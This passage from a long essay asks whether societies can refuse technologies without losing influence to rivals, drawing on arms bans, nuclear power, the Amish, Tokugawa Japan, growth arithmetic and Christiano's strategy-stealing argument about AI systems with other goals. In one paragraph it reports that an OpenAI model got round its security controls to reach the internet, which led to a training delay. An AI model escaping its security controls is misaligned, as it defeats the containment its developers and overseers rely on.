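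Drago is more persuasive about the order of inventions. Like Sandberg, he thinks people can develop some protective technologies first, such as defences against computer attacks. He also gives the example of renewable energy. For a long time it couldn't compete with fossil fuels on price, but people worried about the climate paid for its development until it could. Similarly, the American government paid for the technology to reach the Moon long before any market would have, and in doing so created an early market for integrated circuits.

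These examples show that people can develop a technology sooner, perhaps by decades, but not that they can prevent one permanently. Renewable energy arrived after more than a century of burning coal, and coal plants remained afterward.

Mechanize accepts that societies can easily restrain a technology, such as nuclear power, if a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Its stronger claim is about technologies with unique and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons. The point about substitutes is a large concession for the argument about values, because an objector needs a good substitute. The two sides then disagree mainly about how many important technologies lack a good substitute.

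Drago complains that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology late or not at all, Mechanize can always say that the technology's advantages weren't decisive. To avoid this, one would have to estimate the advantages before looking at who adopted the technology. A wheelbarrow lets a person move far more than they could carry, so its absence from Mesoamerica counts against the claim that people adopt efficient methods soon after they become possible. Mesoamericans had the wheeled figures for over a thousand years, which weakens the reply that they just needed more time.

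Other critics of Mechanize think that humanity could become better at making collective decisions. Rival states may take the easiest path, but states that learned to coordinate could choose together which technologies to develop. Even a delay could be valuable if it gave them time to prepare. Better coordination might let states refuse a technology together, but it wouldn't give them a substitute for one they couldn't do without.

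Individual decisions can also have large effects. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. If his superiors had believed the warning and launched a nuclear attack, the survivors might have lost much of the technology that Mechanize considers inevitable.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely disagreements about history and technological change. They also warn that believing in such a transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. If each country builds a technology because it is sure the others will, they may all end up with it, and that outcome will look like proof that the technology was inevitable.

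Fisher and Severini also note that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a general law of accelerating technological progress, based on the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Capabilities, order and social form

Mechanize makes three claims that need separate evidence: societies acquire the same capabilities, they acquire them in roughly the same order, and certain social structures must emerge along the way. The first has the most support. People in both hemispheres independently learned to grow crops, keep records and build cities. This agrees with Clancy's view that major technological paradigms tend to appear eventually.

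The order in which these capabilities appeared was much less regular. In Mesopotamia, people smelted copper more than a thousand years before the first cities. In Mexico, Teotihuacan grew to perhaps 100,000 people before metalworking reached the region. The Inca had bronze tools and an empire but no writing, while the Maya had writing and a concept of zero before they had any metal tools.

Social organization varied even among societies with similar technology. Drago notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own, and their people coordinated in other ways. Maas mentions the cities of the Indus Valley, which had a script, trade and monuments but seem to have been more egalitarian than the first states elsewhere.

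This variety matters most to people who object to institutions. Mechanize uses the Aztecs and the Spanish to suggest that such societies tend to have kings and nobles. But the people of Tlaxcala, which Cortés passed through on his way to the Aztec capital, had much the same crops, tools and buildings as the Aztecs. Cortés found no supreme ruler there, and wrote to the Spanish king that its government resembled those of Venice, Genoa and Pisa. Someone who refused to live under a king could have lived there with this technology, but would still have had nobles, taxes and war.

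## Whether societies have managed to refuse technologies

The people of Tlaxcala could do without a king because they had another way to govern themselves. If a step has no alternative, people who object to it can only refuse it and hope to keep their influence. According to premise 3, they will lose it to those who take the step. They might avoid this if their rivals also refuse, or if the step brings so little advantage that they lose almost nothing by refusing it alone. Societies have tried to refuse many technologies, but refusing one that nobody much wants is a poor test of the premise.

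### Seven refusals

Six of the cases below come from Sandberg's review of past bans. The seventh, nuclear power, comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has studied why people leave valuable technologies unused.

| Technology | Who refuses it | How well the refusal has held | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Most countries, since the late 1990s | No confirmed human clone | Hardly anyone wants it |
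| Blinding lasers | Parties to a 1995 protocol | Little sign of them, though lasers that dazzle exist | Revulsion and low military interest |
| Weather warfare | Parties to a 1977 convention | No militarily useful method exists | It never worked well |
| Chemical weapons | Nearly all states, under a 1993 convention | Some hidden stocks and several attacks | Taboo, inspections, fear of retaliation |
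| Biological weapons | Nearly all states, under a 1972 convention | A large secret Soviet programme | Taboo, and difficulty of control |
| Nuclear power | Some countries, such as Italy since 1987 | Decades in some countries, while others kept building | Fear of accidents, and other sources of energy |
| Genetically modified crops | Much of Europe, since the late 1990s | Little planting there, a great deal in the Americas | Distrust, and ordinary crops to fall back on |

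The ban on cloning people has held best, but Sandberg thinks it succeeded simply because demand was so low. Mechanize adds that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a serious competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago. A church that opposes cloning has therefore got what it wanted while giving up almost nothing.

The weather convention is an even weaker test. American forces tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War, but the method was limited and unreliable, so the states that signed gave up something they couldn't really do. The protocol banning blinding lasers is more informative. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought mass production was close, and said this was the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Still, an army that gives up blinding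 lasers keeps its rifles and artillery, so it loses little by being humane.

Chemical weapons are a harder test, because armies had used them on a huge scale in the First World War. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas but never used it on each other's troops. Japan did use gas in China, which couldn't reply in kind, and Iraq later used it against Iran. This pattern suggests that fear of retaliation was much of the reason states held back. A state that refused on principle to own such weapons would have had to rely on its enemies' scruples or deter them with some other threat.

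An international organisation enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and Sandberg considers it fairly effective. No equivalent organisation enforces the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but kept developing them in secret, so the countries that complied were behind in this field for years without knowing it. The Soviet Union never gained lasting power from its lead, but the countries that complied could not have counted on that.

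Some countries refused nuclear power or genetically modified crops while others adopted them. Italy and Germany remain rich without reactors, and the European countries that refused modified crops have plenty of food. Premise 3 fails for these two steps, or at least the countries that refused have lost too little influence to notice. Refusing did them little harm because both technologies have good substitutes, as Mechanize would predict.

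### Two famous bans

People who discuss refusal often cite two much longer bans. China's emperors supposedly closed the seas to trade from 1371 to 1727 and moved people inland from the coast, and the Ottoman sultans supposedly forbade printing until 1727. If accurate, both would be strong evidence that a great power can refuse an important technology for centuries, and then perhaps suffer for it.

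Sandberg considers the content, length and effect of both bans highly debatable. The Chinese policies targeted pirates and rebels and supported the tribute system, through which foreign rulers traded with the court. Their aims and severity changed from one dynasty to the next, and the Ming government itself legalised some private overseas trade in 1567. The emperors wanted to control who sailed and had no general objection to ships.

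There is little evidence that the Ottomans ever had a comprehensive ban on printing. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the 1490s, and Armenian printers followed in the next century. Sandberg suggests that the ban may be largely a story Europeans told to explain why they thought the empire was backward. Anyone who cites the ban as proof that refusing a technology ruins a civilisation may be repeating that story. Tokugawa Japan's restriction of firearms is a better example of a long refusal, though its rulers faced few foreign rivals.

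### When bans hold

Sandberg concludes from the cases he reviews that a ban can work if the technology requires large, expensive and visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, if few people want it, and if a single authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, if the incentives are strong, or if many parties are involved.

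Nuclear weapons meet the first condition. Governments couldn't keep the general principles secret, but they could restrict access to the materials, processes and key components. Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than the law to limit the number of nuclear states. Encryption doesn't meet this condition. In the 1990s the American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but anyone could send the code over the internet, and Mechanize says the effort collapsed within five years.

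Many failed bans had nothing to do with moral values. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied against it. The American music and film industries supported bills against gramophones and video recorders. These cases show that powerful interests can delay a product, but they are poor evidence of what happens when people sincerely believe a technology is wrong.

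Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself. Decades of drug laws drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, while criminals kept making them and invented new ones. Researchers want funding and prestige, and businesses fear lawsuits, so both are easier to deter than criminals. People who object to a technology therefore have more reason for hope if only large, open laboratories could develop it than if a small gang could make it.

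"None of the bans have been watertight," Sandberg writes. How much a violation matters depends on the technology. If a secret clinic cloned one child, opponents of cloning would be appalled but their influence would hardly change, whereas a secret laboratory that made a controllable plague might change who ruled the world. An imperfect ban can therefore protect people who refuse a technology from losing influence, as long as those who break the ban can't turn their advantage into power.

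Refusing a technology is harder to sustain when many countries must all take part. If 50 countries each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of developing a forbidden technology, any one of them has a 95% chance of holding out for 50 years, but the chance that all 50 do is only about 8%. Over 1,000 years, a single country's chance is 37%, and the chance for all 50 is practically zero. Real countries don't decide independently. A treaty with inspections makes each less likely to defect, while the first defection may set off others. Still, for a worldwide refusal to last as long as a national one, each country must be far more reliable.

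### Temptations that people resisted

Because weak demand explains so many successful bans, the best evidence would come from technologies that somebody had a strong reason to want. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but didn't pursue it because of concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor. A company that drops a product because it might harm strangers would count, but not one that drops it for fear of bankruptcy.

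The group has investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in each:

- Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power, in the countries that restricted it: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

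These are rough orders of magnitude, and each depends on what would have happened if people had gone ahead, but the sums are large. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, compares them with the roughly $2 trillion a year the world spends on defence.

Geoengineering shows that a society's refusal of a technology may depend on very few people. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* reports that scientists had a taboo against publishing on the subject, and that only one or two papers appeared each year before 2006. Then Paul Crutzen, a prestigious climate scientist, published an article on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers increased more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents still stopped many outdoor experiments, partly by arguing that nobody had shown the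 method to be safe, which nobody could do without experiments.

Refusing a technology can make it more expensive, which gives people another reason to refuse it. This happened with nuclear power. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of building reactors by a steady fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply, and costs rose. Korzekwa says that safety oversight increased American construction costs tenfold. After a few decades, nuclear power was so expensive in many places that electricity companies avoided it even if they had no moral objection to it.

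American restrictions apparently slowed reactor development in other countries as well. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that countries building new reactors still use designs from before 1970. It argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes one of these centres, the work typically doesn't move abroad. This is a serious problem for premise 3, which assumes that somebody else will take the step. A country that leads a field may be able to refuse the next step without a rival overtaking it, because its rivals were mostly copying. This doesn't apply to technologies that others have already built, since copying is much easier than inventing.

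Review boards had little reason to approve challenge trials. People blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but few blame it for the deaths that a month's delay allows. Less strict countries didn't gain much, either. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts says those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

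Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone could have captured the value in all three cases. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air for everybody, and a vaccine company might have earned little more by finishing two months earlier. If nobody stood to gain much personally, these cases show that societies often pass up large shared benefits, but they are weaker evidence that a state or company would give up a decisive advantage over its rivals.

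### Paths untaken

Matthijs Maas has made a much broader survey, listing about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, avoided or abandoned a technology, though he says that many need much further analysis. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), describes a wide range of examples. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

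Few of these cases clearly involved a moral decision. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The flying shuttle was introduced only in 1733, after 5,000 years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it earlier. A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network, and infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. Maas finds real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. He still thinks the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict.

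The list probably leaves out many refusals, because a weapon that a committee rejected may be recorded only in a classified file. Maas also warns that historians may misread the rejections they do find. When a government gives up a promising technology out of caution, people may assume that it was never workable and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

But someone who searches for cases of restraint will also find cases where people had little reason to want the technology. Maas mentions that early American electric cars lost ground because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. Petrol cars could also travel much further without a long stop, so buyers who didn't care about looking masculine still had a good reason to prefer them. Some of the nuclear programmes ended because an ally offered protection, which made the bomb less necessary.

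Secrecy also hides failures. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention looked more successful than it was until around 1990, when defecting scientists revealed the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme to outsiders. A society that refused a useful weapon and was conquered as a result may have left no record of its reasons.

These biases affect different estimates, so they don't cancel out. Forgotten decisions lead to an undercount of refusals, while hidden violations and lost societies make refusing look safer than it was. Premise 3 is about what a society loses by refusing, so the second error matters more here.

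### Fifty years or a thousand

*Muddling Along* notes that most of the global pauses in its evidence lasted about 50 years, and that there is much less evidence for pauses of anything like 1,000 years. It cites nuclear power in the United States, where no reactor started between 1978 and 2013 was ever finished. Ordinary regulation was enough to produce this gap, and the rest of the economy kept growing, though someone in 1978 might have expected such a long gap to require a war or a police state.

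According to the essay, a global police state would probably be no better than normal institutions at keeping a ban going for 1,000 years. Either would have to last a generation, and that generation would then have to convince the next to maintain it. If even the elite stopped believing in the police state, its weapons wouldn't save it. So whether people can refuse a technological step for centuries depends on how well they teach their values to their children.

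AI companies are a current example of how long rivals can wait without falling too far behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that September, after one of them got round its security controls to reach the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model for at least six weeks, without any incident having prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued in the meantime (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at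 a competitive disadvantage. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. None of this is refusal in the sense of premise 1. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. The companies have shown that they will give up weeks of a lead measured in months, and they want laws that would make their rivals do the same.

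### How the Amish choose

Refusing technology is less of a burden for a group that refuses only some of it. The Amish, an Anabaptist group like the Hutterites, judge each technology by its likely effect on their community, despite their reputation for rejecting all modern technology. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, sets its own rules, so neighbouring districts may reach different decisions.

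Most Amish communities forbid their members to own cars, because a family with a car could easily live, work and socialise far from its neighbours. But members may hire a driver to visit relatives or go to hospital. Many districts forbid a telephone in the house, where it might replace visits and interrupt meals, but allow a shared one in a shed at the end of a lane. They avoid the public electricity grid but may run workshop tools on compressed air, batteries or solar panels.

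Kelly, who spent time with Amish communities for *What Technology Wants*, describes how they adopt new devices. A member who likes gadgets asks the bishop for permission to try one, and agrees to give it up if the bishop later objects. The neighbours watch how it affects his family and work. They can reverse the decision, which is hard once everyone depends on a technology.

This practice separates a capability from the part of it that people dislike. The Amish want to travel but don't want car ownership to scatter them, so hiring a driver gives them most of the benefit. An outright ban on motor vehicles would make them give up far more. In the earlier model, partial refusal replaces a forbidden step with a slightly different one that is permitted. It can't help someone with a side constraint against the capability itself, such as a pacifist who objects to any kind of weapon.

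The Amish population grew from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in the mid-2020s, because the Amish have large families and most of their children join the church. They pass on their values to the next generation more successfully than most institutions do. But they live in a country where other people run the army, hospitals and engine factories. American courts protect their right to live as they do, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They would have had a much harder time as an independent state with an aggressive neighbour.

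### Using what others have made

An Amish passenger in somebody else's car uses a technology without fully adopting it. The Catholic Church has drawn a similar but more careful distinction in medicine. The Church forbids abortion, and researchers used cells descended from fetuses aborted decades earlier to develop or test several COVID-19 vaccines. AstraZeneca grew its vaccine in such cells, while Pfizer and Moderna used them only in testing.

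In December 2020, the Vatican's doctrinal office issued a *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines*. The office said that Catholics could take vaccines developed or produced with cells derived from aborted fetuses if they had no ethically irreproachable alternative. It reasoned that a recipient's cooperation in the original abortion is so remote and passive that the duty to avoid it doesn't apply during a grave danger like the pandemic. It insisted that using the vaccines must not imply approval of abortion or of using the cells. It also asked companies and governments to produce vaccines that wouldn't trouble anyone's conscience.

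The Church still forbids Catholics to perform abortions or approve of them, but it decided that this constraint doesn't cover everything that follows from somebody else's abortion. A Catholic country could therefore refuse to take part in such research and still vaccinate its people as quickly as its neighbours. Not all objectors would accept this, as some Catholics refused the vaccines anyway.

Suppose that other countries take one objectionable step a year. A refusing society that can't use the results is 50 steps behind after 50 years. If it can adopt each result five years later, it stays five steps behind and reaches technological maturity five years after the leaders, with its rule intact. That is soon enough unless the leaders have already used their lead to gain permanent control.

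The method works only if somebody else takes the steps. If half the countries doing the research adopted the same rule, progress might fall to one step every two years, and if all of them did, it would stop. Glover doubted that asking "What if everyone did that?" could settle whether an action is right, but asking it does show that this policy can't work for everyone. Old results can last, since the fetal cells keep dividing in laboratories and nobody needs another abortion to maintain them. But if a new capability required new tissue, someone would still have to be willing to provide it.

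The society also depends on its suppliers, who decide what to develop and what to charge, and who can cut it off, as the United States did when it restricted China's access to chip-making machines. Some steps, unlike developing a vaccine, also yield no product that another country can import. For example, a country can't enjoy the safety of a world police force if it refuses to let the police in.

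Much of this dependence goes unnoticed in peacetime. European countries that grow hardly any genetically modified crops feed their animals imported soya, most of which is modified. Italy has had no working reactors since 1990, but it buys a good deal of electricity from France, which gets most of its power from nuclear energy. If the French had also voted against nuclear power, Italy would have had to burn more gas or buy electricity from another neighbour with reactors.

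## What refusing a step costs when others take it

Italy could give up nuclear power without losing much because France was willing to sell it electricity and had no wish to conquer it. Premise 3, that people who refuse a step lose influence to those who take it, applies mainly to societies with less friendly neighbours. Even if refusing a technology does such a society little harm in peacetime, it may lose its independence once its rivals have used the technology to grow stronger.

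### Choice in the short run, selection in the long run

Historians who study a single invention usually find people making choices, while those who compare societies over thousands of years are more likely to find them all moving in the same direction. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that both can be right because they work at different scales. In his theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, military and economic competition keep the development of technology and society on a fairly fixed course. Groups can live as they like for a while, but if their choices make them weak, rivals eventually conquer, impoverish or frighten them.

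Suppose fifty kingdoms each decide whether to adopt the musket. One king thinks muskets are cowardly, another can't afford them, and a third buys them because a relative makes them. Each decision depends on personality and accident. But if kingdoms with muskets usually defeat kingdoms without them, muskets will be nearly everywhere three centuries later, and someone could have predicted this without knowing anything about the kings.

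The theory becomes circular if we decide which choices were strong by looking at who survived. A better test is whether societies adopt technology faster when they face more competition. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that they do, because countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption.

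Weapons fit this pattern. According to *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, non-Western countries since at least 1850 have generally adopted new arms much faster than other new technology. Their rulers often had sophisticated weapons while the rest of the country was still at an early stage of development. This is some comfort to people who object to other steps, because rivalry may at first force them to take only those that matter in a war. But a country that buys its rifles abroad depends on whoever sells them, and it may eventually need factories of its own.

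### Farmers and foragers

Selection can work even when no ruler decides anything. In Assadi's example, farmers displaced healthier foragers because they could feed more people from the same land. Suppose a valley can support 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Even if each farmer is half as good in a fight, the farmers as a group are five times as strong.

The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Stone Age people couldn't coordinate across a continent, so a band that preferred foraging could decide only for itself, and its decision didn't stop the farmers in the next valley from multiplying.

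Assadi presents competition as a plausible interpretation of the genetic evidence, but it need not explain every case. Some foragers may have taken up farming because they wanted its products. Farmers had settled the plains of northern Germany by about 5000 BC, but people on the Danish coast, who had plenty of fish, kept foraging for roughly another thousand years. Anyone who studied them for a century during that time would have concluded that farming put no pressure on them.

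### Japan with and without rivals

In 1979, the American writer Noel Perrin popularised the story that Japan gave up guns for more than two centuries. Portuguese traders had brought firearms to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. The warlords soon had their own gunsmiths, and by the 1570s some had thousands of gunners. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) compares what followed with the "military revolution" in sixteenth-century Europe, as a kind of experiment on whether gunpowder causes such revolutions. Both regions were full of rival rulers, and their armies changed in similar ways.

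The wars ended in the early seventeenth century, after the Tokugawa family won control of Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns licensed gunsmiths and restricted who could own a gun, but they never abolished firearms. Lords kept guns in their castles, schools taught gunnery, and farmers used guns to scare boar and deer away from their crops. The main change was peace, which left people little reason to buy more guns or improve the ones they had. Japan is therefore a weak example of a society that refused a useful technology on principle. Its rulers could neglect guns because nobody could punish them for it.

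That changed in 1853, when an American squadron arrived with modern artillery. Within five years the shogun's government had signed treaties that opened ports to foreigners and limited Japan's control over its tariffs. In 1863 and 1864, Western warships bombarded two domains that had attacked foreigners or refused their demands. Men from those domains helped overthrow the shogun in 1868 and dominated the Meiji government that replaced him. They built railways, shipyards and a conscript army, and abolished the privileges of the samurai, the warrior class to which most of them belonged.

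Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng argue that geopolitical concerns decisively shaped the divergence between Japan and China in this period, and that economic factors such as trade and population were not enough to explain it. But China also faced threats, and in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why it failed to modernise its state when Japan succeeded. Dafoe's theory requires only that threatened societies that fail to adapt tend to lose, as China did in 1895, when it lost a war to Japan and had to give up Taiwan.

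Japan recovered quickly from falling behind. Only about fifty years after the American ships arrived, it was strong enough to defeat Russia, because it could copy what others had spent centuries developing. It could survive a long delay because it was willing to change its mind. Copying would not have helped if the Japanese had had a side constraint against modern weapons.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

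Suppose two societies start with equal resources, but one refuses a step and therefore grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 3%. After *t* years, the slower society has (1.02/1.03)^*t* times the resources of the faster one. After 100 years this ratio is about 0.38, so the slower society holds 27% of their combined resources. After 500 years it holds less than 1%.

Its people needn't be poor. After 500 years of 2% growth, they have about 20,000 times the resources they started with. But their rival has 2.6 million times its starting resources, and success in a war or an auction depends on how much each side has relative to the other.

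A refusal that slows growth is far more dangerous than one that reduces output by a fixed share. If a society gives up a tenth of its output but then grows as fast as its rival, it holds 47% of their combined output after both a century and a thousand years.

Growth can't continue forever, so the slower society may eventually catch up. Suppose maturity limits each society to 1,000 times its original resources. The faster one reaches the limit after 234 years, when the slower one has about 9% of their combined resources. The slower one reaches it 115 years later, and they are equal again. This assumes that the refused step only delays maturity, and that the faster society doesn't use its lead to take the other's land.

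Competition also reduces the number of usable paths. Suppose the fastest of the ten separate routes in the earlier model allows growth of 3% a year, the next 2.8%, and so on down to 1.2%. Suppose also that a society loses its influence if it ends up with less than a tenth of the resources that it and one rival on the fastest route hold between them.

| Years of competition | Routes fast enough to keep up | Value systems that accept at least one of them |
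|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 200 | 6 | 93% |
| 500 | 3 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 59% |

All ten routes lead to technological maturity, but most become useless to a society whose rival is patient enough. People who object only to the two fastest routes can still take the other eight, but none of those is competitive over a thousand years.

The table assumes that one route always stays the fastest and that strength is a single number. In *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness. He points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The Amish are slow to adopt technology and would do badly in a war, but their population has grown about three times as fast as the US population since 1900, so they would do well if the contest were to have the most grandchildren. If there are more ways to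 compete, more routes may remain usable.

### Conditions that could protect refusers

Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage could keep competition from deciding the future. Without at least one of them, he finds it hard to see how people could prevent an evolutionary future. Such a future could be good or bad. Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary, since a government might choose to set up markets and elections because it likes their results.

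A world government could forbid practices that would otherwise give some group an advantage. Assadi notes that the largest political units have grown from foraging bands to superpowers, so a world state would continue a long trend. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

People might form a world government by agreement or by conquest. Assadi points out that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country that already has 15% to about 95%, which could be enough to conquer everyone else. People who refuse a step might be able to negotiate protection if the government forms by agreement. If it forms by conquest, they have probably already lost their influence to those who took the step, as premise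 3 predicts.

Independent powers can also restrain themselves. One of Assadi's examples comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved one spot over every day. The fishers enforced the system without any outside power. Governments likewise agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

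These agreements were relatively easy because everyone wanted to keep the fish or the ozone layer, and CFCs had substitutes. A society that refuses a step on moral grounds needs its rivals to give up an advantage they may see nothing wrong with.

With a strong defensive advantage, people could ignore their competitors and still keep what they have. The sea once protected isolated foragers in this way. Assadi suggests the example of the Andaman Islanders, because farmers could not compete with them for land until ships could reach the islands. Weapons can have a similar effect. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of the influence.

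In the growth example, the slower society is safe for about 236 years if an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, and for about 472 years if the attacker needs a hundred times as much. Each tenfold improvement in defence adds only another 236 years, so no fixed advantage is enough while the difference in growth continues. A fixed advantage might be enough if growth stops. When each society's limit is 1,000 times its original resources, the gap peaks at just under ten to one, so a ten-to-one advantage would keep the slower society safe. Defence may be easier across the distances between stars, though Carlsmith is surprised at how confident some people are about this.

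### A lower bound

Assadi combines his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't give numbers, but suppose these chances are 60%, 70% and 50%. The lower bound is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

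The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. If it were only 80% likely in that case, the bound would fall from 21% to about 17%. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its affairs. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, Assadi's adjustment reduces the original 21% to about 19%.

He wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. To get the bound below 1%, someone equally optimistic about each condition would have to think each one nearly 80% likely to hold, even if the earlier ones had failed.

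The 21% is not the chance that premise 3 is true, because refusers could also lose in a future that the winners chose and are delighted with, such as one that follows a successful conquest. Assadi's conditions stop competition from deciding the future but don't guarantee refusers a say in it.

### Why the present may mislead

Modern countries do many things that seem to weaken them but cause no obvious harm. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Political constitutions and the customs of world religions have also lasted for centuries without clearly being the most competitive arrangements. One might reasonably conclude from this that competition is weak.

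Assadi gives two reasons why this may be temporary. The first is that most people now live far above subsistence, so they can spend resources on things they value. If a fixed supply of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. People struggling to survive would be less able to act on principles that require sacrifice.

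This depends on population growth, and birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to maintain the population. That could change if groups with large families keep growing while others shrink, but it would take a long time, and many children in the growing groups might adopt the habits of the majority.

Assadi's second reason is the speed of technological change. When the best kind of army or company changes every few decades, competition has little time to eliminate the others. If technological change slows or stops, the same practices will remain advantageous for much longer, and the societies that use them will have time to displace everyone else.

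This makes it hard to learn about the far future from recent refusals. The European countries that avoid genetically modified crops have done so for only about thirty years, in a rich and peaceful region, during a period of rapid change. Under Assadi's assumptions, almost any result so far would be compatible with refusal being a severe disadvantage over a thousand years.

### The case that most values cost little

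Most values concern what to do with resources, and people can compete for resources first and decide how to use them later. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012. Shulman imagined two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to create happy lives and another that only wants to spread. The first can spread almost as quickly as the second and create happy lives afterwards. Its machines would need to carry extra instructions, which Shulman thought might slow them by only a trillionth.

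Instrumental convergence means that societies with very different goals have reason to acquire the same means. Shulman adds that postponing the goals themselves puts these societies at little competitive disadvantage. The delay may be very long, however, and Assadi is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, generalised the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He considered a world in which humans control 99% of resources and AI systems with other goals control 1%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it.

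If this is true, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with a share as large as the AI's. Each group should do as well as the AI, so together they should keep about 99% of the influence. Likewise, if a hundred equal human societies differ only in what they want to do at the end, none has an advantage over the others.

Christiano considers this a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. Several apply to human rivals:

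- Children may not share their parents' values. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future would have had no clear way to act on them.
- A group may have a weakness that its rival lacks. Humans need food and clean air, so an AI could threaten them with a plague that would not harm it.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. A simple ideology might spread by argument in a way that a subtle one can't.
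- A minority might threaten to destroy everything unless it receives half, and a majority that cares about the world can't copy the threat.
- People who don't mind risking a catastrophe can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious people have to avoid.

In response to the essay, Wei Dai doubted that successful copying should be the default, because people make mistakes about their own goals and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to use it. Another reader imagined a cowboy who plans to copy his opponent in a duel and learns too late that the opponent's strategy is to shoot first. A defender of the essay replied that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy is available from the start, so the cowboy could have decided to shoot first himself instead of waiting to copy his opponent.

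A cowboy with a rule against shooting first could not.

### Why refusing a necessary step is different

Strategy-stealing works when rivals differ about ends, but it can fail when they differ about means, because the strategy to be copied may include a step that one of them refuses. A church that forbids the genetic alteration of embryos can copy its rivals' farms, universities and investments, but not their altered citizens, even if those turn out to be the main source of the rivals' strength.

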